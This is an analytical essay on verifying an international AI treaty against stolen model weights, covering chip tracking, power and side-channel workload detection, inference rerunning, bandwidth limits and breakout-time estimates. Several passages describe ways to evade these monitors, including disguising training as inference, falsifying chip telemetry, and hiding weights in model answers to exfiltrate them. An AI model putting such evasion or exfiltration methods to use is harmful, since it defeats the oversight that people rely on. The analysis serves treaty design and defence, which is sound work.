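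Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 15 percent of the chips. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of computing equipment. These sites averaged 157 MW, about 16 times the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

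The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024 despite American export controls. Someone who only wants to run a stolen model needs far fewer. A 0.1% error in counting the world's chips would leave about 20,000 unaccounted for, enough for more than a thousand 16-chip clusters.

### People, records and inspections

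A covert project also depends on its staff keeping it secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and proposes three ways of learning what such people know. Whistleblower programmes could offer rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings with inspectors. Interviews might reveal contradictions between employees' accounts. National intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept messages without the suspect government's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies.

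These methods work best against large projects, and running a stolen model takes far fewer people than developing one. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of revealing it each year. With 287 people, the chance that someone reveals it within a year is 94 percent. With ten people it is about 10 percent, rising to 63 percent over ten years. A government would choose staff it trusted, which would lower these odds, but a treaty lasting decades would give a small team a long time to slip up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that personnel-based methods could weaken as AI does more of the engineering.

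Financial audits and the records of equipment suppliers might provide leads too, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

Inspectors could follow up a lead with a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that the host government hasn't declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections. An inspection could settle a well-founded suspicion about a particular building, but inspections are a poor way to search a country because inspectors must know where to go. A room with 16 H100s would not even breach the draft treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has more optimistic findings, but they don't apply at that scale because the paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

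### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers worry that a state could hide a cluster on the seabed, where cold water would cool it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW and find that power and cooling are manageable but repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand.

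A working site would be hard to detect. In most coastal waters its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation. Its transformers would hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick this up, which would usually put it inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so inspectors would probably need sonar images to confirm what they had heard.

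Construction and repair would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a seabed site needs. Satellites can track those ships and watch the few shipyards that can build the pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat is less likely to choose the seabed than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

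Repairs matter less for running a finished model than for training one, because a broken server stops only the copies on that server. Microsoft left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 percent failed. But the pod holding them drew only 240 kW, and a site of that size doesn't stand out on land, so a thief would gain little by putting it in the sea.

### A stolen model on declared chips

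Inspectors who know where a cluster is can attach instruments to it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and used them to build a classifier. It distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not in the recordings used to build it. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights, which never happens during inference.

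They also disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. After being trained on the other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, and an additional rule raised that to at least 98 percent. A chip's built-in sensors provide similar information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 98 percent using them, but only 43 percent on the hardest disguise it tested. But the operator's own software reads those sensors, so a dishonest operator could report false readings.

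An inspector might be able to detect a large training run from a meter on a data centre's main supply, without a probe on every chip. The power draw of a large run rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern in simulated meter readings. With five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs.

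The method Kimpson and colleagues tested raised a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods without training. That would be about three a day at each meter, so inspectors would have to combine readings over a longer time. Over a whole day, the method caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found, with false alarms in one run in a thousand. In small tests, that disguise made the operator use roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. The researchers have not yet tried the method at a real data centre, and machinery with a similar rhythm could also set it off.

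These results are encouraging for a cap on training but offer little help in detecting a stolen model. The probe can recognise inference by unfamiliar models because it responds to features that different models share. For the same reason, inspectors cannot use it to determine whether the chip is running the model its owner declared or a stolen one.

More detailed measurements might eventually identify the model a cluster is running. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. Inspectors could compare the design they detected with the declared one. But sensors good enough to do this would also give the inspectors, or anyone who tampered with their equipment, another way to steal the model.

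Inspectors could instead look for any undeclared work, whichever model was doing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes comparing the total declared work with what the chips should have been able to do. If the declared jobs ran more slowly than expected, or the chips used more power than those jobs needed, the chips were probably running something else.

The comparison would be imprecise, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends it mostly for cases where a small undeclared share is not a major concern. Here it would be, because a 1 percent margin of error at a facility with 100,000 H100s could hide 1,000 chips, enough to run 1,000 to 35,000 copies of the stolen model in the reference case. To rule out undeclared use of 16 chips, inspectors would have to account for the facility's work to within 0.016 percent.

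### Checking which model gave an answer

Rerunning a sample of the work does identify the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program uses random numbers to choose one. Inspectors who have the declared model and the same random numbers can ask it the same question and should get almost exactly the same answer. Small differences arise even when everybody is honest, so inspectors need to know how much disagreement is normal, and *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to find out.

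If an operator secretly replaced the declared model with a stolen one, the answers would stop matching the declared model's. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample. If 1 percent of the answers came from another model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. If only one in 10,000 did, inspectors would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance.

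The same check could prevent some thefts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in the model's answers. In a test on a model with about 30 billion parameters, rerunning the answers cut the share of outgoing information that could carry hidden data to under 0.5 percent. The paper estimates that an intruder who could otherwise remove a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days with the check in place.

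Rerunning covers only the answers that inspectors record, so it would miss a stolen model that shared the facility but sent its answers by another route. Inspectors could look for such traffic with devices that copy the data passing between chips, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, engineers would have to modify or redesign networking hardware to capture all of that data.

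The inspectors also need a trusted copy of the declared model, which a spy could steal. Researchers are trying to split models into a large part that is useless on its own and a small part that the owner keeps private, so inspectors could rerun most of the work without holding a complete model.

### Limits on traffic between servers

Another approach restricts what declared chips can do by slowing the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. Every 6.2 seconds, each group had to send out 812 GB of proposed changes to the weights and receive as much back, a rate of 131 GB a second in each direction. If the same group were answering questions, the text would take up only about 85 KB a second, so training needed roughly 1.5 million times as much traffic.

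The methods described earlier for training across many sites over slow connections reduce the difference between training and inference traffic. Scher and Thiergart assume that such methods could cut training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 MB a second, which is still about 150 times what inference needs. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 KB) a second, which would make training around 100 times slower while leaving room for ordinary use.

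The limit would also slow the loading of a stolen model. At 125 KB a second, the 1,000 GB of weights in the reference case would take about 93 days to reach one group of chips. But the declared model would load almost as slowly, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection every 48 hours or so. Inspectors would have to check what the operator loaded during these connections, for example by allowing only models on an approved list.

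Slow connections could also prevent inference with very large models. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory in total, too little for the stolen model even if the thief stored each weight in half a byte. Inspectors could be fairly sure that chips connected only in groups of four were not running it, but the chips' owner couldn't run any other model of that size either.

Clymer, who built the satellite classifier, doubts that such limits would stop reinforcement learning. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, he points out that much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at its tasks, which are inference and need little communication. A party could run these attempts on its declared chips and update the weights on hidden ones. Clymer assumes that about 5 percent of a country's chips might be hidden, and notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of things such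 as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15 percent. He thinks the existing prototypes leave enough slack for this strategy to work, and that training would hardly slow without stronger checks.

The best reply comes from Clymer himself, who proposes three stronger checks and expects any one of them to be enough against today's training methods:

- Inspectors could account for more than 95 percent of the computing or memory in use.
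- They could erase the servers' memory every few minutes.
- They could rerun answers so precisely that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry anything hidden. Current prototypes manage about 1 percent.

When he first wrote the post, Clymer knew of no demonstration that met any of these standards. In a later edit, he judged that developers could probably build such demonstrations at short notice and expected the first prototypes within months. He estimates that evading the checks would take at least a year, which might give governments time to develop more robust ones. His estimate does not cover the case where AI systems are by then quickly inventing new training methods.

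Clymer designed these checks to slow training, but the memory check might also work quite well against a stolen model, because a model has to be in the chips' memory to run. In his example, a rack of about 100 chips has 19,200 GB of memory. The stolen model's weights would fill about 5 percent of that, which is the whole margin he considers acceptable for stopping training, so inspectors looking for a stolen model would need a smaller margin.

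A reader's comment under the post suggests examining the memory directly to confirm that every model there matches one inspectors already know about. This is probably the most direct test for a stolen model, but inspectors would have to run their own software on the machines and trust the chips to report their contents accurately. Clymer left it out because he wanted checks that don't depend on trusting existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible solution, a secure processor that would work alongside each AI chip and could record its memory. It would sit in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

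### Why inference is harder to find than training

Running a stolen model would probably be harder to detect than training a frontier model. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the reference case would keep 10,000 H100s busy for 117 days, giving inspectors months to notice it. The chips would work in step and draw power in a recognisable pattern. A stolen model could answer a few questions and then sit unused on a disk for a month, and its copies could run in different places because they don't have to communicate with one another.

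Declared chips also run inference routinely, as the treaty permits. Under a strict cap, any sign of a large training run is suspicious, whatever the model. To identify illicit inference, inspectors have to establish which model is running, but most of their instruments detect only whether chips are doing training or inference.

Training and inference could also become harder to distinguish by their physical signatures as developers use more computation for inference, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The paper finds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

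### Sixteen chips and larger clusters

The draft treaty leaves 16 H100s undeclared, which is enough to run the stolen model. They would draw about 16 kW, roughly as much as 15 American homes. Satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times larger, and a cluster six times larger fits in a 12-metre container. No published method would reliably find such a small cluster, whether it was in a hidden room or among the chips of a large declared facility.

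A much larger cluster of 1,000 H100s might also escape notice, because it could fit in a building that looks from above like a small hotel or clinic. The thief could run between 1,000 and 35,000 copies of the model on it. The cluster would be easier to find if the laboratory noticed the theft, because intelligence agencies would then know roughly when it happened and could concentrate on the few governments able to steal the model.

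The risk of detection limits how far a thief can expand. A government that wanted to serve millions of people with the model, or to run hundreds of thousands of copies to do AI research, would probably need well over 10,000 chips. In a cluster that size, the cooling equipment would begin to stand out, more staff would know the secret, and the missing chips would be harder to explain.

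## How much would theft shorten the path to a forbidden capability?

Inspectors may find a covert cluster too late. Nuclear arms controllers measure this danger by breakout time, the time a state would need, after deciding to cheat, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The American government estimated that the 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Negotiators wanted a year so that other governments could notice a breach and act before Iran had the material.

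How much theft would shorten the path depends heavily on what a state starts with. Enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so a state that stole a stock of 20 percent uranium would have only the last tenth left to do. A stolen AI model gives a similar head start.

### Breakout time as a sum

For AI, breakout time runs from a party's decision to break the treaty until it has the forbidden capability. Roughly:

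breakout time = gathering chips + training + research and refinement

The parts can overlap, and a party might finish some of them, such as gathering chips, before it signs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A cluster of 10,000 would be 1.5 percent of that median and cost about $300 million at 2025 prices. A government that set such a cluster aside before a treaty would begin its breakout with the chips already in place, instead of having to divert them from factories and data centres under inspection, which could take years.

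Theft replaces the training time with the time needed to break in and copy the files. It also removes much of the research. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, describes weights as a "unique culmination of many different costly prerequisites" in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. These include the experiments and abandoned runs before the final training run, and Epoch AI has found that most research computing goes to such work. If they used three times as much computing as the final run (a ratio chosen only for illustration), a party that started from nothing would need four times as long as for the final run alone.

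If the stolen model already has the forbidden capability, the thief only has to gather chips. If the treaty forbids a more advanced capability, such as superintelligence, the thief still has to do the research needed to advance beyond the stolen model.

### The reference model on 10,000 hidden chips

Suppose a party secretly holds 10,000 H100s, about as many as it could hope to hide from satellites, and wants the trillion-parameter reference model with a further 10^25 FLOP of post-training. The second and third columns use the draft treaty's assumption about chip speed. The last two are based on Epoch AI's lower estimates of the speed chips sustain in practice, and on the assumption that all the post-training is reinforcement learning.

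| Step | Train afresh | Steal | Train afresh, slower chips | Steal, slower chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the reference model | 117 days | No training | 11 to 26 months | No training |
| Add 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 12 days | 2 to 8 months | 2 to 8 months |
| Total | 129 days | 12 days | 13 to 33 months | 2 to 8 months |

Getting into the laboratory might add months, and copying out the weights adds a little over two days. But breaking in doesn't expose the hidden cluster, and a party could do it before the treaty existed.

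Theft saves less time for a party that has more chips. At the draft's speed, it saves 3.2 years of training with 1,000 hidden H100s, 12 days with 100,000, and a little over two days with 500,000. A government with a very large hidden cluster would gain little from skipping the final training run, though it might still gain a lot from the research behind it. Theft matters most to a party that could not have trained the model in secret.

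### Detection time and response time

A treaty prevents a breakout only if detection and response together take less time than the breakout. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its nuclear inspections this way. It aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year, because low-enriched uranium needs more work before it can be used in a weapon. By the same logic, a treaty that covered stolen weights would need faster detection than one that covered only training runs.

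Responses to secret nuclear programs have often been slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006. Military action can be quicker. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, about six months after its intelligence service obtained photographs from inside the building.

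Neither sanctions nor a strike would have been fast enough to stop a 129-day breakout. If the slower chip speeds are more accurate, training from scratch takes one to three years, which leaves time for a strike but probably not for sanctions to work. A thief who needs only two to eight months might finish before either could work, even if an intelligence agency noticed the cluster on its first day.

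A response also achieves less against a thief than against a violator training its own model. Bombing a cluster halfway through a training run leaves the violator with a half-trained model. If the cluster is running stolen weights, bombing it destroys the chips, but the thief can keep another copy of the weights on a disk and run them on other hardware.

The MIRI researchers who defend the draft treaty expect leaders to act much faster than they have over nuclear programs. They describe enforcement that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can end with destroying AI infrastructure. They argue that a government which believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would treat a suspected project as a matter of survival, and that others would know this and be deterred. This is plausible for a government with that belief, but one that is only worried about AI would probably want strong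 evidence before bombing a nuclear-armed rival, and collecting evidence takes time.

It is also unclear what evidence would be enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that nuclear deterrence rests partly on radar that can detect missile launches, and on each side knowing that the other can detect them. The sign of a dangerous AI project might instead be a disputed judgement by experts. A theft would probably give an even weaker signal than a forbidden training run, since the thief's chips may only be running ordinary inference.

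### The estimate in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* (July 2026) contains the most detailed public attempt to estimate how fast a covert project could go. It is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that earlier wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, and it recommends a course the project calls Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal. With one, the United States and China place their chips in data centres that each can audit, raise the permitted level of AI together, and pause in the mid-2030s at models that match the best human experts. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040.

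*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) is by Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario's text. The project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and the power use of large sites. For the other 1.5 percent, it assumes the worst case, in which a government has hidden them all and is using them to train the most dangerous AI it can. Even then, the project calculates that the covert effort would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish within about ten years.

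The AI Futures Project has given different figures for the hidden share. Its supplement on covert projects gives an 80 percent range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI chips for a competent Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal and leaves no unambiguous evidence. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, it said that the branch about a covert Chinese project assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the scenario's 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. MIRI's guess for its own treaty is between 10,000 and 500,000, so the scenario's covert project is at the top of MIRI's range and has 50 times as many chips as the thief in the example above.

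A reader in the same discussion could not understand why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. The pause begins in 2030, when the leading laboratories are about a year from superintelligence. The covert project can read nearly all of the world's AI research, because Plan A requires companies to publish it, but it doesn't match top experts until about 2043 or reach superintelligence until about 2044. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power drives progress, and that the covert project has far less of it. About half of the 200 million chips go to AI research, and the covert project has a two-hundredth of that number.

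The project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) gives the rule of thumb behind this answer. Ten times less computing for research makes the final acceleration toward superintelligence about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. With 200 times less computing, an acceleration that would have taken one year takes about 60, with a range of 18 to 120. The scenario's 14 years is much shorter, probably because the covert project borrows so many methods from published research. The gap between the two estimates shows how much a cheat's progress depends on what leaks to it.

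The estimate also depends on how many chips the inspectors find. If they missed 5 percent, the share Clymer assumes a country might hide, the covert project would have 10 million H100-equivalents. That would be only a tenth of what the legal research effort has, and by the same rule one year's work would take about six years, even without help from published methods.

The AI Futures Project is very confident that no covert project would exist by 2040 in the scenario, because the parties would by then have lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect a site without exposing its secrets. Neither technology is ready today. The AI Futures Project is less sure about detection without them, but still thinks inspectors would very likely find a cluster of 500,000 chips. One participant in the discussion put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70 percent if governments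 had already dismantled their chip industries.

### What happens to the estimate if the weights leak

These figures are for a covert project that has to train its own models, and Plan A relies on security to stop it from stealing the legal ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the legal models are kept in data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices as they enter and leave. *Suggestions For Further Work* acknowledges that the plan depends heavily on this security. In the scenario, the two countries become confident in their defences in time to resume scaling in January 2030. They could stay paused for longer if they were not confident, but the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether thieves can take the weights. The Plan A project also lists better limits on distillation among the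 open problems.

Suppose the defences fail in 2035, after the legal laboratories have reached the level of top experts and paused. The covert project immediately gets a model that it would otherwise have matched in about 2043. If its last step to superintelligence still took a year, it would finish in 2036 instead of 2044, before the scenario's target date for aligning such systems with human wishes. The theft would remove eight of the fourteen years that Plan A relies on.

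Theft would also give inspectors less time to find the project. If the 70 percent estimate covers ten years, and the odds are the same every year, the chance of discovery is about 81 percent over the fourteen years from 2030 to 2044 and 51 percent over the six years to 2036. These figures are rough, because the 70 percent is one person's guess about a different world and the dates come from a story, but theft would lower the chance of discovery whatever the exact numbers. A slow covert project is a tolerable risk largely because it has to stay hidden for so long, and theft would greatly shorten that time.

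Plan A also makes security more important because legal laboratories keep improving their models until the mid-2030s, so a thief who waits gets a better one. Under a full halt, such as the one in MIRI's draft, a thief gains nothing by waiting.

### Would the parties cheat?

*AI 2040* assumes that both governments fear superintelligence enough to sign an agreement. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion think that fear would also stop them from cheating. Others disagree, and one replied that in simple two-player models, each country can gain power by building an AI somewhat stronger than the level that is best for both, so two very frightened countries would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. The response was that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

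Theft makes breaking the limits more tempting. Secretly building a rival to the legal laboratories would take years of work on hundreds of thousands of hidden chips, with a good chance of exposure, while a party that steals can get the same model with an intelligence operation and a modest cluster. It can also tell itself that it isn't racing, only keeping a reserve in case the other side cheats, and the other side can reason the same way.

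The best evidence against this pessimism is that a stolen model is less useful to a government that expects it to be dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, compares AI with nuclear weapons in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A state's own warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions powerful AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers. A government could accept this about superintelligence, though, and still feel safe running a stolen model that its owner has already run for a year.

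### Plan S and the chips that remain

Several critics ask why governments willing to sign Plan A would not go further and remove the means of a breakout. They propose a variant of what the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, an indefinite halt. In one reader's version, from the LessWrong discussion, the parties destroy many existing chips, the factories and their equipment, and disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The reader guesses that the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, so the collapse of the deal would not immediately start a race.

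Under Plan S, gathering chips is the longest step in the sum above for everyone except a party that has already hidden some, so hidden chips would matter more. One of the scenario's authors objected that 100,000 secret chips give little advantage in Plan A, where the legal fleet keeps growing, but might give a large one in Plan S, where hardly anyone else has chips. The author imagined 2040 under Plan S, with stalled talks on restarting AI and a covert project that has improved its algorithms ten or a hundred times over and is a few years from automating AI research. The author did not think it obvious which plan would fare better.

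The main counterargument is that chips wear out. The same reader believes most chips fail after about five years of use, so a covert project that cannot buy new ones would shrink. MIRI also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they burn out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. Wear matters less to a thief than to someone training a model. The reference model needs only 13 working H100s to run, so a party that began with 10,000 could lose 99 percent of them and still use it.

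Leaving the chip industry in place creates the opposite problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that computing power would keep growing under Plan A, making any later race much faster. It estimates that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes the final acceleration about five times faster. The acceleration would therefore be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. If the last stretch took a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. No government could organise a response in that time, even if nothing had been stolen.

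The AI Futures Project's remedy is to build the new data centres where the other side can destroy them, so that a party that quits loses most of what it has gained. The scenario puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that this would be stable. Nuclear arsenals deter partly because enough weapons would survive a first strike, whereas data centres within an enemy's reach would not, which gives each side a reason to act early in a crisis. The remedy also would not work against a covert cluster, because the other side would not know its location.

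### Doubts about whether the politics could work

Friedman's larger complaint is that the plan solves the easier problem of detecting violations without giving either government a reason to keep accepting the rules as their relative power changes. The terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones most likely to put off Washington. He also notes that, according to the project's own review, the core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring is either not started or behind schedule, yet the scenario allows about three years to go from prototypes to accounting for nearly all the world's chips.

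The scenario's authors share some of this doubt. Friedman reports that they individually put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent, and estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Astral Codex Ten favors being finished with the agreement in a decade or two, partly because the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years before the United States left.

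The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI 2040 scenario's plan describes how governments would see each other's computing and how they could destroy it, but includes hardly any procedure for settling disputes in between. This gap bears directly on response time. In the scenario's example, a worrying Chinese result in 2031 ends with the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other by phone. In reply, one of the scenario's authors said that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still considered the plan a clear improvement on having no deal.

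Without a procedure for handling a suspected theft, the victim would have to persuade the other side to open a site, or persuade allies that a strike was justified, with evidence that might consist only of odd network traffic and an informant's report. Even a standing panel with a fixed deadline would probably need weeks to reach a decision, but the refinement in the worked example takes only 12 days at the faster speed.

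### If the stolen model can do AI research

The analysis so far assumes that the thief adds a fixed amount of training to a fixed model. But a stolen model that can do AI research might improve itself, which would also reduce the training the thief still has to do. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In defending its treaty, MIRI argued that AIs were not yet good enough to drive progress but might soon be, which would make verification harder.

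A thief who took such a model could use copies of it as research staff. With 10,000 H100s, the thief could run between 5,000 and 175,000 copies on half the chips, based on the range estimated earlier. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total, so the copies could at least match them in number.

The other half of the chips would have to run the staff's experiments, leaving little computing power for each copy. Each would have one H100 if there were 5,000 copies, and a thirty-fifth of one if there were 175,000. OpenAI devoted about 870,000 H100-equivalents to research in 2025, which would be more than 170 each even if spread across 5,000 people. Many improvements to AI depend on experiments, because nobody knows whether a change to a training method helps until someone has trained a model with it.

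How much this slows the thief depends on how large the experiments must be. MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent innovations needed less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments. At the draft's assumed speed, 5,000 H100s could run about 40 experiments of that size a day. A single test at 10^25 FLOP would occupy them all for 23 days, but OpenAI's research fleet could finish it in about three hours. One participant in the LessWrong discussion believes that roughly 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, which would leave the thief able to make very little progress. Both estimates could be right, since a researcher may find an idea in a small experiment and still need a large one to learn whether it works at the frontier.

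The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the total slowdown from having less computing, and it already allows for AI doing the research on both sides. A thief with 10,000 chips has about a hundredth of OpenAI's research computing in 2025. Under the rule, that hundredfold gap would make the same work about 36 times slower, with a range of 12 to 64, so a year of OpenAI's progress would take the thief about 36 years. The rule describes the last stretch before superintelligence, and it is less reliable when applied to a project this much smaller. Even so, it would have to be wrong by a wide margin for the thief to get far beyond the frontier in a year or two.

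In an open race, such a thief would fall behind at once. Under a halt, a project advancing at a thirty-sixth of the old pace would still be the only one advancing, and MIRI's treaty might have to last for decades. The project would also speed up with every improvement that reduces the compute that experiments need. *Suggestions For Further Work* therefore raises the question of how governments could steer legal research toward methods that work only at large scale, which would help the monitored laboratories and be nearly useless on a hidden cluster.

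Treaty designers could also make the stolen model worse at AI research. In *AI 2040*, the models that the two countries release to the public are deliberately bad at it, which would limit what someone could gain by distilling them. This would not help against a thief who reached the versions that laboratories keep for their own staff, which are the ones a government planning a breakout would want.

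## What if the thief never signed the treaty?

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. A government that stayed out of an AI agreement could therefore steal a model from a signatory's laboratory without breaching it. It wouldn't have to declare its chips or admit inspectors, and it could run the model openly, sell access to it or publish the weights.

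Outsiders also matter to governments deciding whether to sign, because a pause achieves little if someone else carries on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together without binding anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would have that long to bring other countries in, unless an outsider stole one of their models and caught up at once.

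### What an outsider could do with a copy

The danger depends mainly on how many chips the outsider has. A country with 10,000 H100s could keep improving a stolen model while the signatories stood still. It could also train the reference model from scratch in about four months, so theft would save it time but wouldn't be essential. In a post defending the draft, MIRI says it is vital that countries with very many advanced chips join. It expects economic incentives to persuade them, because most depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both.

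A country with few chips can't compete in an AI race, but it can use a stolen model for work that needs only a few running copies, such as hacking. For example, the FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, when 16 H100s cost around $500,000. MIRI argues that countries without many chips could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost. The higher cost would matter to a company with customers, but a spy agency can afford to pay far more for each answer.

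Other countries might matter more for the people they admit than for their chips. A small state could offer laboratories and legal shelter to developers from countries that had signed. MIRI worries that signatories might secretly move research to such places, and that even a few leading researchers who emigrated could greatly help an outside project. Theft would make this worse, because how the developer trained the model isn't in the stolen files, but people who have worked on similar models know much of it. A signatory could also keep a stolen copy in the host country and run it remotely while its own declarations stayed accurate.

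Some countries outside the treaty would cooperate. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI.

### How the draft treats outsiders

Under the draft, signatories would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outside countries, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent chips in signatories' data centres, where inspectors would monitor the work. Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban these rentals too, and could block outsiders from using AI models over the internet. MIRI also suggests banning imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country still pursued superintelligence,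 signatories could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its hardware.

The table compares how these measures would affect a country that has to train its own model and one that has already stolen the reference model.

| Measure | Country that must train a model | Country with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Very effective, since training in one year takes about 3,200 H100s | Limits the number of copies, but 13 H100s can hold the model |
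| Monitoring or banning rented chips | Stops large training runs | Little effect if the country has a few chips of its own |
| Blocking access to signatories' models | Makes it harder to copy them by distillation | Little effect |
| Sanctions | Can apply pressure throughout the project | Can punish the theft but not undo it |
| Sabotage or strikes | Can interrupt a training run at a large site | Destroys chips but leaves any spare copies |

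An embargo would have to be nearly perfect to deny someone 16 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought enough computing power into China through 2025 to equip about 41,000 sites with 16 chips each. Chips wear out, but a country that started with 1,000 H100s and lost a fifth of the remainder every year would still have 13 after 19 years. The embargo would do much more to keep that country from offering a commercial service or running large-scale AI research.

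Blocking access to signatories' models might even encourage theft, because a country with no lawful way to use a leading model would have more reason to steal one. Theft would do less to weaken the reward for joining, which is supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters. A country with a stolen model and few chips would still want that access, although it would have to accept monitoring to get it.

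The draft would also forbid signatories' citizens and companies from funding, teaching, equipping or otherwise helping anyone who does banned research, anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such work could face arrest. This rule would probably still have most of its value after a theft, because it keeps the thief from getting expertise that the stolen files don't contain.

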